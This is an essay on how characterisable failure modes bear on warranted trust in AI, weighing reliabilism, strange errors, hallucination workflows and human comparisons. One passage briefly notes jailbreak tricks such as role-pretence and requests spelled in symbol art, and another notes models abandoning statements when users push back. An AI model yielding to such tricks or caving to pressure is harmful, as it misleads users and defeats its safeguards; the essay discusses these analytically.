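# How characterisable failure modes bear on warranted trust in AI systems

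## What are warranted trust and a characterisable failure mode?

Warranted trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a willingness to rely on it, based on good evidence that it will do what people rely on it for. A failure mode is a kind of failure, such as a valve sticking shut or a brake cable snapping. Engineers have long made machines safe enough to use by listing failure modes in advance and designing around them, for example by adding a second valve or a separate handbrake.

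Machine-learned AI systems are hard to treat in this way because their behaviour comes from a training procedure that adjusts millions of parameters to fit data, not from rules that someone wrote out. The resulting system may be right on most inputs and wrong on others for reasons its makers cannot explain. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contrasts traditional engineered systems, where trust rests on evidence that includes a characterisation of their operating limits, with AI systems, which are opaque and unpredictable.

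Practitioners often describe trustworthiness in similar terms but want different things from a system. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), someone working in defence surveillance wanted actions to have predictable outcomes. Someone in insurance wanted repeatable or grounded results and no data leaks. A third, in enterprise modernisation, said "I don't trust AI at all" and looked to human validation and quality gates around the model for safety. Meeting one of these demands can leave other problems in place. For example, a perfectly repeatable system can still make the same errors every time, in cases nobody thought to check.

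Whether trust in an AI system can be warranted when nobody can describe its failures beforehand depends a good deal on what we mean by "warranted trust" and "characterisable failure mode".

### Reliance, trust and warrant

To rely on a system is to act on its output without first establishing that it is right. An insurance claims handler who pays whatever the software recommends, without opening the file, relies on the software. The handler may do so willingly, for lack of time, or on a manager's orders. Trust is an attitude, the willingness to rely on the system, and whether it is warranted depends on the evidence behind it.

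Computer engineers sometimes do not distinguish the attitude from the behaviour. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define trust as "accepted dependence", and allow that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling, as when there is no alternative supplier. They suggest gauging one system's trust in another by how little provision it makes for tolerating the other's failures. The demand for good grounds appears instead in their definition of dependability, the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted".

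Some philosophers doubt that a machine can be an object of trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, sorts theories of trust into rational, affective and normative accounts. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what they are trusted to do. The affective account adds that they will do it out of goodwill, and the normative account adds that they will do it because they ought to. All three accounts require confidence in the other party, a belief in their competence and some vulnerability to what they do, and people can meet these conditions with an AI system. But AI has no feelings or moral responsibility, so it cannot act out of goodwill or obligation.

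Ryan distinguishes trust from reliance by how people may properly react when something lets them down. Someone can feel betrayed by a friend who gives away a secret, but only disappointed by a lift that is out of order. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff may find him reliable, but he could not betray them, because they never trusted him. Under the rational account, this would have to count as trust, so Ryan concludes that the account actually describes reliance. He also thinks that talk of trustworthy AI draws responsibility away from the companies that build and deploy the systems.

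Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey this dispute and find that accounts of trust commonly treat it as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. Philosophers disagree about what the factor is and whether an algorithm could have anything like it. Reliance is the epistemic part of trust, which concerns reasons for believing the output, and the question about failures is almost entirely about this part. People can have better or worse grounds for stepping into a lift, for example, even though lifts have no goodwill. "Trust" therefore has its epistemic sense from here on, and anyone who agrees with Ryan can read it as "warranted reliance" without losing anything. Ryan's account is less neutral in treating judgements of reliability as predictions from past performance, because whether past performance is enough is in dispute.

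Trust also needs an object, something the system is to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) argues that all trust in AI is contractual, meaning that a person trusts a system to keep some commitment, and that any discussion of trust should make this "contract" explicit. The contract might concern accuracy on a certain class of claims, equal treatment of applicants, or privacy. A system can deserve trust on one of these and not on another. The paper quotes the researcher Robert Hoffman, who is positive that his word processor will handle simple documents and just as confident that it will crash when a document gets long.

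Under their definitions, a system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system if they perceive it as trustworthy in that respect and accept vulnerability to its actions, so there is no trust without risk. The trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by measuring people's trust in the system, degrading its ability to keep the contract, and measuring their trust again. If their trust does not change, it was caused by something else, perhaps an attractive interface. Trust can therefore be unwarranted even when the system is trustworthy.

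The causal definition agrees in most cases with the evidential one given at the start of this section, because a trustworthy system usually produces trust through good evidence. The definitions differ when honest evidence misleads. Suppose an insurer tests a bad system on a fairly drawn sample of claims that happens to be easy, and the system does well. The insurer's trust is mistaken but warranted by the evidential definition, and unwarranted by the causal one because the system's trustworthiness did not cause it. The evidential definition suits someone who has to decide today and cannot deliberately impair the system to see whether trust changes. Under both definitions, trust needs more than belief to be warranted. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that a person can believe a system will keep its contract for reasons unrelated to whether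 it can.

One passage in Jacovi and Miller comes very close to making describable failures a condition of trust. It considers a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no task, which is no better than chance. A user can still know where to believe this model, though it seems impossible to trust, if an explanation shows that it does well on some kinds of case and badly on others, as a credit-scoring model might for different groups of applicants. The explanation does not change the model's accuracy. Jacovi and Miller conclude that trust in a model's correctness differs from trust in its general performance, and requires the user to know the patterns that separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong.

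If this is a requirement on all trust, it is hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. They accept both "intrinsic" trust, which a user gains by following a system's reasoning and finding it sound, and "extrinsic" trust, which comes from watching the system behave well under a sound evaluation, as a doctor earns trust through a long history of correct diagnoses. *Trust in AI* (2022) builds on the behavioural kind. It scores a model's trustworthiness on a contract as the subjective likelihood that the model will succeed, given the available evidence of its behaviour. This score can be high even when nobody knows where the model fails.

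### Faults, errors, failures and failure modes

The vocabulary of failure comes from the engineering of dependable computer systems. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines a failure as a system's departure from its specified or implicitly expected behaviour. The cause is a fault, such as a broken component or a design mistake. Faults lead to failures through errors, which are incorrect values in the system's internal state. An error may or may not spread far enough to cause a failure.

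An insurer's claims system might have a date reader that cannot reliably read handwriting. This weakness is a fault, which stays dormant until a handwritten claim arrives. The reader then records 7 January as 1 January, which is an error. If the policy covered both days, the error does not affect the decision. If cover began on 3 January, the system refuses a valid claim, which is a failure.

Usage varies between fields. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts ISO/IEC/IEEE definitions in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, which reverses the first two links of the chain. People in machine learning call any wrong output an error, whatever happened inside the system. Here, "error" will also mean a wrong output, because the internal states of AI systems are seldom legible. "Failure" keeps its broader sense of a departure from a system's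 specification or from what people could reasonably expect of it. Avižienis and colleagues observe that a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification was at fault, and that failures can for this reason be "subjective and disputable". A chatbot that will answer any question has a very thin specification, so whether it has failed depends mostly on what people could reasonably expect of it.

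Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". Its examples include an engine that does not start and timeout logic that acts too early. Avižienis and colleagues describe failure modes by whether the content or the timing is wrong, whether the system signals the failure, whether all users see the same wrong result, and how bad the consequences are. The closest engineering precedent for a characterisable failure mode is their design goal of a fail-controlled system, which fails only in modes that its specification describes, and only to an acceptable extent. Such a system might, for instance, send nothing when it would otherwise send nonsense.

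A failure mode is characterisable when people can state its conditions, form, frequency and severity in advance, well enough to act on. A label alone is not enough to plan around. For example, a claims manager who knows only that a system can refuse a valid claim doesn't know when to expect it.

The conditions are the circumstances that cause the failure, here a handwritten date. The form is what goes wrong, here that the system misreads the date and refuses the claim. Frequency requires two numbers: how often the conditions arise and how often the system fails when they do. Keeping these numbers separate makes it possible to predict how errors will change when the business changes. If 5% of claims have handwritten dates and the system fails on every one, it gets 5% of all claims wrong. If a new group of customers would raise that share to 10%, anyone can predict before the new claims arrive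 that the errors will double.

The severity of a failure is the harm it does, and it determines how often the failure can be tolerated. Bloomfield and Rushby describe risk as severity multiplied by frequency. In the scheme of Avižienis and colleagues, each level of severity generally has its own maximum acceptable probability. The same error rate cannot be acceptable for both a payment that arrives a day late and a refusal that delays an operation.

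Knowledge of a failure mode has to reach the person who relies on the system. Suppose the supplier's engineers discover that their model fails whenever some internal value passes a threshold. A claims handler who cannot see that value cannot use the discovery unless someone turns it into a warning on the screen. If the model instead fails on handwritten dates, the handler can recognise those cases by looking at the page.

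Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) include this point in their account of warranted reliance in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*. They ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output, verify it, contest it or hold back. One of their conditions is that the system communicate its limits, and what to do about them, while the user is deciding whether to rely on it. A general disclaimer does not meet this condition. They argue that a source can be reliable on average and still leave its user without adequate grounds in a particular case. Calling a failure mode characterisable therefore means that someone can characterise it in time to act on it.

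### Random, systematic and unpredictable errors

Three hypothetical systems each process the same 1,000 insurance claims with 95% accuracy, so each gets about 50 wrong. System A errs at random, with a 5% chance of error on each claim in every run. System B always errs on the 50 claims with handwritten dates, and the insurer knows this. System C errs on a fixed set of 50 claims in every run, but nobody has found what those claims have in common. Every wrong decision costs the insurer the same amount.

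They differ in whether an error recurs when the system gets the same input again, and in whether anyone can predict where errors will occur.

| System | Does the error recur on a second run? | Can anyone say in advance where? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only by chance | No; every claim carries the same 5% risk |
| B | Yes, on all 50 claims | Yes; on handwritten dates |
| C | Yes, on all 50 claims | No |

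System A makes random errors. The chance that it gets a given claim wrong on two runs in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400, so only two or three of the 1,000 claims are likely to go wrong both times. The total number of errors will also vary from run to run, typically by about seven either side of 50. No one can predict which claim it will get wrong next, but the insurer can budget for a 5% error rate. Errors that are random in this sense can therefore be predictable in some respects, although everyday speech treats "random" and "unpredictable" as synonyms.

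Measurement science also treats individual errors as unpredictable but their spread over many readings as predictable. JCGM, the joint committee responsible for the field's international vocabulary, defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies "in an unpredictable manner" over repeated measurements. It then notes that the random errors of a set of repeated measurements form a distribution with an expected value and a variance.

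B and C make systematic errors. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2015) describes a failure that consistently occurs under particular conditions and that people can reproduce by deliberately applying those conditions. A failure can meet this definition even if nobody knows what those conditions are. An engineer can reproduce C's errors by resubmitting the 50 claims, without knowing which feature of the claims causes the errors.

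C's errors are also unpredictable, because nobody can yet state in advance the conditions that produce them. This depends on what people know, so it can change quickly. If a clerk notices that all 50 claims came in on one garage's invoice template, C becomes a system like B. The same clerk could study A's errors for a year without finding a pattern, because they have none. A fourth kind of system guesses at handwritten dates and is right half the time, so its errors are random but everyone knows where they occur.

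Measuring the answer to the first question does not answer the second. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. Because accuracy cannot distinguish predictable failure from random failure at the same rate, they propose further measures. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, take the share *p* of successes, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over the tasks. With enough runs, system A has *p* = 0.95 on every claim and scores 0.9², or 0.81. Systems B and C have a *p* of either 0 or 1 on every claim, so both score a perfect 1. The measure therefore distinguishes A from the other two but not B from C, even though the insurer can hand the claims that B gets wrong to a clerk and cannot do this for C. The paper treats predictability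 separately, through the confidence that an agent states in its own work, which is different from a person knowing the conditions of failure.

Rabanser and colleagues go further and prefer a system whose failures people can expect to one whose failures are rare but impossible to foresee, a principle they connect with practice in aviation and nuclear power. The preference is easy to defend when error rates are equal. When the unpredictable failures are rarer, whether it is right depends on how much rarer they are, how much harm each does, and what it costs to deal with the expected ones. An insurer with expensive clerks might reasonably prefer one unexplained error in 10,000 claims to system B. Whether unpredictable failures are acceptable also depends on how the system is used. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may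 be a useful assistant but unacceptable working alone.

The first question is also harder to answer for real systems, because repeating an input never holds everything else fixed. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that outcomes varied, even though they set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero wherever the models allowed it. They attribute such variation to causes like rounding in the arithmetic and the load that other users place on the servers. Ordinary software has the same problem. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault "elusive" when nobody can systematically reproduce its activation. They hold that most design faults left in large and complex programs are elusive, since they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Such errors look random to a user, but someone who could hold the server load and the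 internal state fixed might well find them systematic.

### The thesis and its rivals

The thesis is that trust in an AI system is warranted only if its failure modes are characterisable. Under this thesis, trust in system B can be warranted if handwritten claims are sent elsewhere, but trust in system C cannot. System A is a harder case because its errors have a known rate and cost but can occur on any claim. Whether its failure mode is characterised "well enough to act on" depends on whether the insurer can accept a 5% error rate.

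The thesis does not require full understanding of how a system works. An insurer can characterise B's failures without knowing why it fails on handwriting. For systems whose failures must be extremely rare, Bloomfield and Rushby want near-complete understanding, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present.

Rival accounts of warranted trust don't require anyone to describe the failures in advance. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified when a reliable process produces it, can treat a good track record as sufficient. A statistical version requires only tests that put an upper bound on the failure rate, whatever the failures are. Another proposal relies on the system's stated confidence, which should drop where the system is likely to be wrong. Checks on the output, by people or simpler software, might also catch errors that nobody foresaw.

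## Is a good track record enough to warrant trust?

An insurer may see no need to ask how a system fails if it has let the system decide 100,000 claims and found 99% of the decisions right. Some philosophers defend this attitude. Others object that the percentage doesn't show what the wrong decisions are like.

### The case for relying on the record

Reliabilism is the theory of justification most favourable to track records. In Alvin Goldman's 1979 version, a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones, and the believer need not understand it. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A good cup makes another good cup more likely only if the machine is reliable, because an unreliable machine makes good cups only by luck.

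Computer simulations run through far more steps than anyone could check. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls such a process "epistemically opaque", because its users do not know everything in it that bears on whether its results are right. If researchers had to inspect every step before believing a result, they could never believe one. Under Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism*, they are justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it.

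If reliability alone were enough to warrant trust, an insurer would be justified in trusting a system it had never tested, provided the system happened to be reliable. Durán and Formanek object that such a theory cannot explain why scientists test their simulations. They therefore add that anyone who counts a method as reliable must have reasons for doing so, which brings their theory close to the idea that warrant depends on evidence.

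Reasons for trust can come from four sources, and a history of successful and unsuccessful use is only one of them. Another is verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. Robustness analysis tests whether differently built models agree, as when researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people. The last source is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

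*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning, where some of these sources are less useful. Verification compares a program with the mathematical model it is meant to implement. A claims system that learned from past decisions has no such model, so the case for trusting it depends more on validation and its track record.

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that when knowledge of causes is as patchy as it often is in medicine, a well-tested system that nobody can explain may serve patients better than a less accurate one that people can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without being sure why it works. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) similarly uses computational reliabilism to argue that a medical algorithm's reliability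 gives doctors reason to trust its results, even when they can't see how it produces them.

These arguments work well against a demand for explanation, but characterising failures is a different demand. Doctors may not know why lithium steadies a patient's mood, but they know how it can fail. It becomes toxic at blood levels not far above the useful level, so they order regular blood tests to prevent this.

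A reliabilist also has to say which cases a reliability figure covers, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. Knowing a system's failure modes helps, because it shows which figure to use. System B from the insurance example is right on 95% of all claims, 100% of typed claims and none of the handwritten ones. All three figures are correct, but a handler with a handwritten claim needs the last one. Nobody knows which kinds of claim system C gets wrong, so the handler has only its overall figure.

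A good record can also come from cases too different from the ones where a system is now used. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software included modules whose good record came from flights of Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and its horizontal velocity was too large for the format the software used to store it. The error sent the rocket off course, and it destroyed itself.

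Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, accepts that success on test data supports confidence in a model, but thinks most sciences require stronger support. He would use opaque models to find ideas and justify those ideas by other means. In one of his cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so they had reason to look for a connection. They then examined which geometric properties mattered most to the network's predictions and used these to formulate a conjecture. The validity of any proof of that conjecture would not depend on the network.

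According to Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, Duede uses the term *brute inductivism* for trusting a model just because it has done well so far. Rathkopf shares Duede's worry about this kind of trust but doubts that science can separate discovery from justification so sharply. In the paper's first version, from 2025, he gives the example of backcountry skiers who plan their day around an AI weather forecast and have to act before anyone can see whether it was right. The claims handler is in the same position, since the system's output is the decision itself and no proof follows it.

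### Roger and strange errors

Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks. His example is a man called Roger, who judges whether pictures show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks that such an error should shake our confidence in Roger's other judgements about cubes, even though it hardly changes his accuracy. Durán reports that Humphreys calls these cases "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and considers them grounds for no longer calling an algorithm reliable.

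The philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply the argument to medicine. In their example, an oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy and an AI system judges her ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and the AI in 990. A reliabilist who only counts errors must conclude that the AI's judgement is better justified.

The arithmetic supports the reliabilist more strongly than it may seem. If both records concern the same 1,000 patients and the question is always yes or no, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. If they never err on the same patient, they disagree on 60 patients, and the AI is right on 50 of them. If they sometimes err together, the AI is right in a larger share of their disagreements. Someone who knows only the two records should therefore expect the AI to be right in at least five out of six disagreements.

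Rathkopf and Heinrichs reply that the records leave out the nature and size of the errors. We can usually ignore these safely in people, because we make similar mistakes ourselves and have a fair idea of how an oncologist might go wrong. We have no such knowledge of an AI system, so we need to consider explicitly what its errors are like.

The errors that worry them most are *strange errors*, which are both subtle and radical. They are subtle because they result from changes to the input that people either cannot notice or would consider irrelevant, and radical because anyone who knew the right answer would find the output wildly wrong. In a famous example, researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Ordinary photographs from the internet can also produce strange errors, without any attacker. In medicine,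 a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses might report a brain tumour as meningitis because of some obscure pattern in a scan.

The definition fits the oncologist example badly. An answer can be radically wrong only if there are many possible answers, some much further from the truth than others. Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that a yes-or-no judgement can be radically wrong, and eligibility for chemotherapy is such a judgement. The AI's ten errors could still do more harm than the oncologist's fifty, but that would be a difference in severity, which is easier to measure than strangeness.

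### What remains once errors have a price

Suppose each of the oncologist's 50 errors does 1 unit of harm and each of the AI's 10 errors does 10. The oncologist's errors then do 50 units of harm per 1,000 patients and the AI's do 100, so the oncologist is the better choice despite making five times as many errors. The AI is better only if its average error does less than five times as much harm as the oncologist's. This is an ordinary expected-loss calculation, and a reliabilist can accept it by recording how harmful the errors are as well as how many there are.

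If a hospital weights errors by the harm they cause, it also has no reason to penalise an error just for being strange. Calling a cube a hippopotamus is very strange but usually harmless. Mistaking a melanoma for a benign mole is an error that any doctor can understand, but it can kill the patient.

The hospital may still have reason to worry about errors it cannot describe, because it has to estimate how much harm they do. Suppose 99 in every 100 of the AI's errors cause a loss of 1 and the other causes a loss of 1,000. The average loss per error is then about 11, so at ten errors per 1,000 patients the expected loss is about 110, more than twice the oncologist's. But a trial with ten errors has a 90% chance of including none of the severe ones. In that case, the hospital would record a loss of 10 and conclude that the AI was five times better than the oncologist. If it knew what the severe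 errors looked like, it could look for them directly or at least include them in the estimate.

Strange errors can also be evidence about how a system works. Roger may succeed because he recognises cubes, or because he responds to something that has so far tended to accompany them. The hippopotamus error makes the second explanation more likely, and so makes it more likely that his success will end when the pictures change. This is probably the best reason to care about Roger's error, but it depends on what the error reveals about his method, so it applies to unremarkable errors too. Durán mentions a classifier that mistook huskies for wolves because it had learned to associate wolves with snow. Anyone might confuse the two animals, but this error showed that the classifier was judging the background.

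The total also leaves out what people could do about the errors. If every wrong claim costs the insurer 1, systems B and C each lose 50 per 1,000 claims. Suppose a clerk can decide a claim correctly for 0.2. Sending B's 50 handwritten claims to the clerk costs 10 and prevents the whole loss. Catching C's errors would mean sending all 1,000 claims, which costs 200, so the insurer is better off accepting the loss. An expected-loss calculation can reflect this difference, but only after someone has found out where B fails.

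The size of a loss also does not settle who should pay for it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that engineers are not to blame for strange errors that nobody could have anticipated, but may be to blame for careless testing or for ignoring that strange errors occur. They therefore recommend compensating patients in ways that do not depend on finding someone to blame.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, holds that a high probability of success is not enough to warrant trust, because trust requires *safety*. An outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so that it very nearly fails whenever someone pulls the cord. The parachute is reliable, but nobody should trust it. He thinks generative AI is similar because it is usually accurate but can easily produce a fabrication.

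Expected loss explains the parachute case about as well. A 1% chance of death is enormous for skydiving. Pritchard says that skydivers' reserve chutes mean they could not easily fail to land safely, but a reserve also lowers the chance of death. If each chute fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail only one time in 10,000.

His lottery example is harder to explain away. Someone who reflects on the odds can be almost certain that a ticket has lost without knowing that it has, whereas someone who reads the result in a good newspaper does know, even though a misprint may well be more likely than a win. Safety and probability therefore differ in this case. Whether the difference matters to trust depends on what the trust is for. A person who wants knowledge has reason to insist on safety, but an insurer can do its job by acting on odds.

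Safety also differs from having characterisable failure modes. A system could be safe even if nobody could describe how it fails, because safety depends on what could easily have happened, not on what anyone knows. But a user who wants evidence of safety has to find out which small changes to a case would make the system go wrong, and in practice this means learning some of the conditions under which it fails.

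### Keeping trust after a serious error

Durán accepts that serious errors are a challenge for reliabilism but denies that a single one shows an algorithm to be unreliable. His defence depends on whether the error is random or systematic, which he would test by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic. Otherwise, the users may just have had what he calls "epistemic bad luck", and they can still regard the algorithm as reliable.

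The test helps diagnose an error but does not show that the error is tolerable. System A, whose errors are random, would usually get the claim right on a second run but would still get about 50 of the next 1,000 claims wrong. If one of those errors could ruin a customer, the insurer needs to know how often such errors happen and how much harm they do, which it cannot learn by calling the error bad luck.

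When an algorithm makes systematic errors, Durán asks what was wrong with the reasons for thinking it reliable. Those reasons may hold only under certain conditions. For example, a face-recognition system may work on bare faces but fail on people in surgical masks. Durán would then have users suspend their trust until the masks come off or someone improves the method. Sometimes the reasons were bad from the start. One network sorted photographs into criminals and non-criminals with about 95% accuracy, but its makers had no theory of criminality that connected faces with crime. In such cases, Durán would replace the reasons for trust with better ones.

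In other cases, nobody has thought of the check that would catch the error. NarxCare, a system that scores patients for the risk of drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán gives the wider community of doctors and scientists the job of catching such errors. They can question an output and compare it with the patient's history.

In each of these cases, trust recovers after someone finds out why the system failed. Durán does not require anyone to have known beforehand, so his theory is more permissive than the thesis that trust needs characterisable failure modes. But his theory still makes continued trust depend on characterising failures as they come to light, which is reasonable for errors that people notice and can correct but of little use when the first failure destroys a rocket. Durán concedes that his conditions probably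 do not cover every serious error, and that relying on the community means a partial return to human judgement.

### Limiting strangeness or predicting it

Humphreys wanted to amend reliabilism by limiting how strange a reliable model's errors could be. Scientists would judge how similar different answers are, and use these judgements to measure how far an output is from the truth. A model would count as reliable only if no input could make it give an answer further from the truth than some agreed distance, δ. For example, the limit might allow a model to call a cube a box, but not a hippopotamus.

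Rathkopf and Heinrichs find two difficulties with this proposal. People can test only some of the possible inputs, so they can never rule out an input that breaks the limit. The limit could also lead a hospital to reject an accurate model that occasionally makes strange errors in favour of a less accurate one whose errors look more familiar, which might harm more patients.

A limit on harm avoids some of this trouble. An insurer can cap the amount that a system may pay out without approval, and the cap will hold whatever the system does. Nobody can enforce a similar limit on how far an answer is from the truth, because measuring that requires knowing the truth. The cap restricts what the insurer is trusting the system with, but it does not make the system's judgements more credible.

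Strange errors would be less of a problem if people could predict them. Rathkopf and Heinrichs hope that a theory of *artefacts* in deep learning, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner has called for, will help. Artefacts are patterns that may help a model predict but that people would not recognise as features of the thing itself. Photographers have such a theory for lens flare. They know which angles of light produce it, so they can avoid it and do not mistake it for an object in the scene.

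*The strangest error*, a blog post from the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS), discusses Rathkopf and Heinrichs's proposal and argues that the prospects for a theory of artefacts are poor. Such a theory would have to predict artefacts without running the model. But the trained model has picked out certain patterns from the endless number that fit its data, and there is no reason to expect another method to pick out exactly the same ones. The post compares this to the philosophical puzzle of "grue", an invented colour that covers green things examined before some future date and blue things otherwise. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so we cannot determine from the observations alone which pattern to project into the future. A theory of artefacts would need a general solution to this problem, and HLRS doubts that there is one.

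Requiring a theory to predict every strange error sets the standard too high. Photographers cannot predict every speck of flare and do not need to. Knowing only which kinds of input made strange errors ten times more likely would let a hospital send those cases to a doctor. The puzzle about induction applies to every predictive science, and people predict eclipses without having solved it. A stronger reason for pessimism is the post's remark that new strange errors will develop as people eliminate old ones, though experiments would have to test whether that is true.

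### Judging the workflow instead of the model

In later work on generative models, Rathkopf asks how scientists can use a model whose errors they cannot eliminate. In the 2025 version of his paper, he called the most dangerous errors *corrosive hallucinations*. Such an error had to be disruptive, meaning that it changed a conclusion or decision and was not a deliberate simplification, such as treating gas molecules as points. It also had to be resistant to anticipation, meaning that researchers had no method for identifying the conditions that made it more or less likely.

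Rathkopf thought errors were usually easier to anticipate in systems that choose between labels. If a radiology classifier does badly on underexposed images, researchers can discover this by varying the exposure. A model that generates a whole molecule or weather map can go wrong in countless ways, and fixing one flaw may introduce another. According to the revised paper, there are about 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences of 100 amino acids, so the training data can provide very little information about most of them.

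His solution is to judge the whole workflow in which scientists use the model, such as the procedures around the protein-structure model AlphaFold. Chemists know how close two atoms can get, for example, so they can penalise or reject a molecule whose atoms overlap, even if they don't know when the model tends to produce one. Only this whole process has to be reliable, including the steps where scientists filter or qualify the model's output before drawing a conclusion.

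The August 2026 revision keeps this solution but drops the word "corrosive" and the test of resistance to anticipation. It now defines a hallucination as an output that misrepresents its target, is not a deliberate simplification, and is false because of the model's own generating activity rather than its training data or the user's input. The revised abstract says that workflows use existing knowledge of the target to stop false content from reaching later inferences, and that these workflows are "units of epistemic evaluation in their own right".

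Under the 2025 definition, it was hard to see how a workflow could manage corrosive hallucinations as such. If researchers have a filter that picks out the outputs most likely to be wrong, they arguably have a method for telling where errors are more likely. The errors would then no longer resist anticipation, and so would not be corrosive. The new definition removes this difficulty because it allows an error to be a hallucination whether or not anyone can anticipate it.

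The proposal also shows that knowledge of the world can partly substitute for knowledge of the system. The chemist needs to know what a possible molecule looks like, which is different from knowing when the model fails. But Rathkopf thinks that people can build such workflows only where a mature science of the target already exists. An insurer can check a payment against the terms of the policy, but it has no comparable theory of which customers are telling the truth. A filter also stops only errors that its designers knew to check for. Hallucinations are often plausible in their details and wrong as a whole, so some will get through to the insurer or scientist who trusts the workflow.

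### Trusting people without knowing how they fail

People trust surgeons, pilots and accountants without being able to list their failure modes. If a good record and a qualification are enough for a surgeon, it may seem unfair to ask more of an AI system.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs would answer that we know more about surgeons than we realise. We know they get tired, misread handwriting and confuse patients with similar names, because we do such things too. We do not expect a competent surgeon to mistake a knee for a teapot. Schneier and Sanders (2025) describe a practical side to this familiarity in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. Human errors tend to come at the edges of a person's knowledge, to occur together, and to vary with tiredness and distraction. People who are bad at calculus often say they don't know the answer.

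Societies have had a long time to build institutions around such errors. Schneier and Sanders mention that casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments afterwards, and bookkeepers enter every transaction twice. A patient can be right to trust the surgeon without knowing any of this, because the hospital staff know which errors to guard against.

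These safeguards require different amounts of knowledge about failure. Rotating dealers makes sense only if the casino knows that long spells at one task cause mistakes. Counting surgical instruments requires knowing that a sponge or clamp can be left inside a patient, but not why or when a surgeon will forget one. An appeal court needs even less, since it can overturn a judgment for reasons nobody foresaw. Trust in professionals rests on a record, a rough idea of how people fail, and checks like these. The human comparison therefore doesn't show that a record is enough by itself, or that people need a full description of every failure mode.

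Pritchard sees a deeper difference: a human expert who gives false information is usually either mistaken or lying, whereas a generative model is indifferent to the truth. His evidence is that models usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user challenges it, which neither a mistaken expert nor a determined liar would do. But if a model withdrew true statements just as readily, that would show only that it gives way to pressure. A source can also be indifferent to the truth and still fail in well-known ways, as a thermometer does when it reads too high in direct sunlight.

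Schneier and Sanders also concede that AI errors sometimes resemble human ones. Rewording a question can change a language model's answer, but it can also change people's answers in opinion polls. Models tend to guess familiar names, such as "America", when the right answer is somewhere more obscure, and they retrieve information better from the beginning and end of a long document than from the middle. Many of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, would also work on people, though spelling out a forbidden request in pictures made of typed symbols would not. People make incomprehensible errors too, but Schneier and Sanders observe that these are rare, often point to a serious problem, and tend to keep a person out of positions of responsibility.

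Schneier and Sanders claim that the errors of language models do not cluster around particular topics. A model might be as likely to say that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong. If this were so, knowing the topic of a question would not help a user decide when to rely on the answer. But they give no counts of errors by topic, and some of their own examples are evidence against the claim. A model that tends to name familiar places will tend to fail when the answer is an obscure one, and a user who knows that models often miss information in the middle of long documents knows where to check.

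The claim also fits poorly with how researchers described AI systems in 2026. Karnatak and colleagues write of failures that are "uneven, opaque, and context-dependent", and of a "jagged frontier", where a model does impressively on one task and fails unexpectedly on a neighbouring one. Errors on such a frontier cluster, but not where human experience would lead a user to expect them. This supports a weaker version of Schneier and Sanders's claim, that people cannot predict where a model will fail from what they would find difficult themselves. The weaker version is more hopeful, because people can learn where the errors cluster, as they once had to learn that tired dealers make mistakes.

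## If errors are random, how far does repetition help?

System A's errors follow no pattern that anyone could learn, but it rarely gets the same claim wrong twice. The insurer can therefore remove most errors, without knowing when they occur, by running each claim several times and taking the majority decision.

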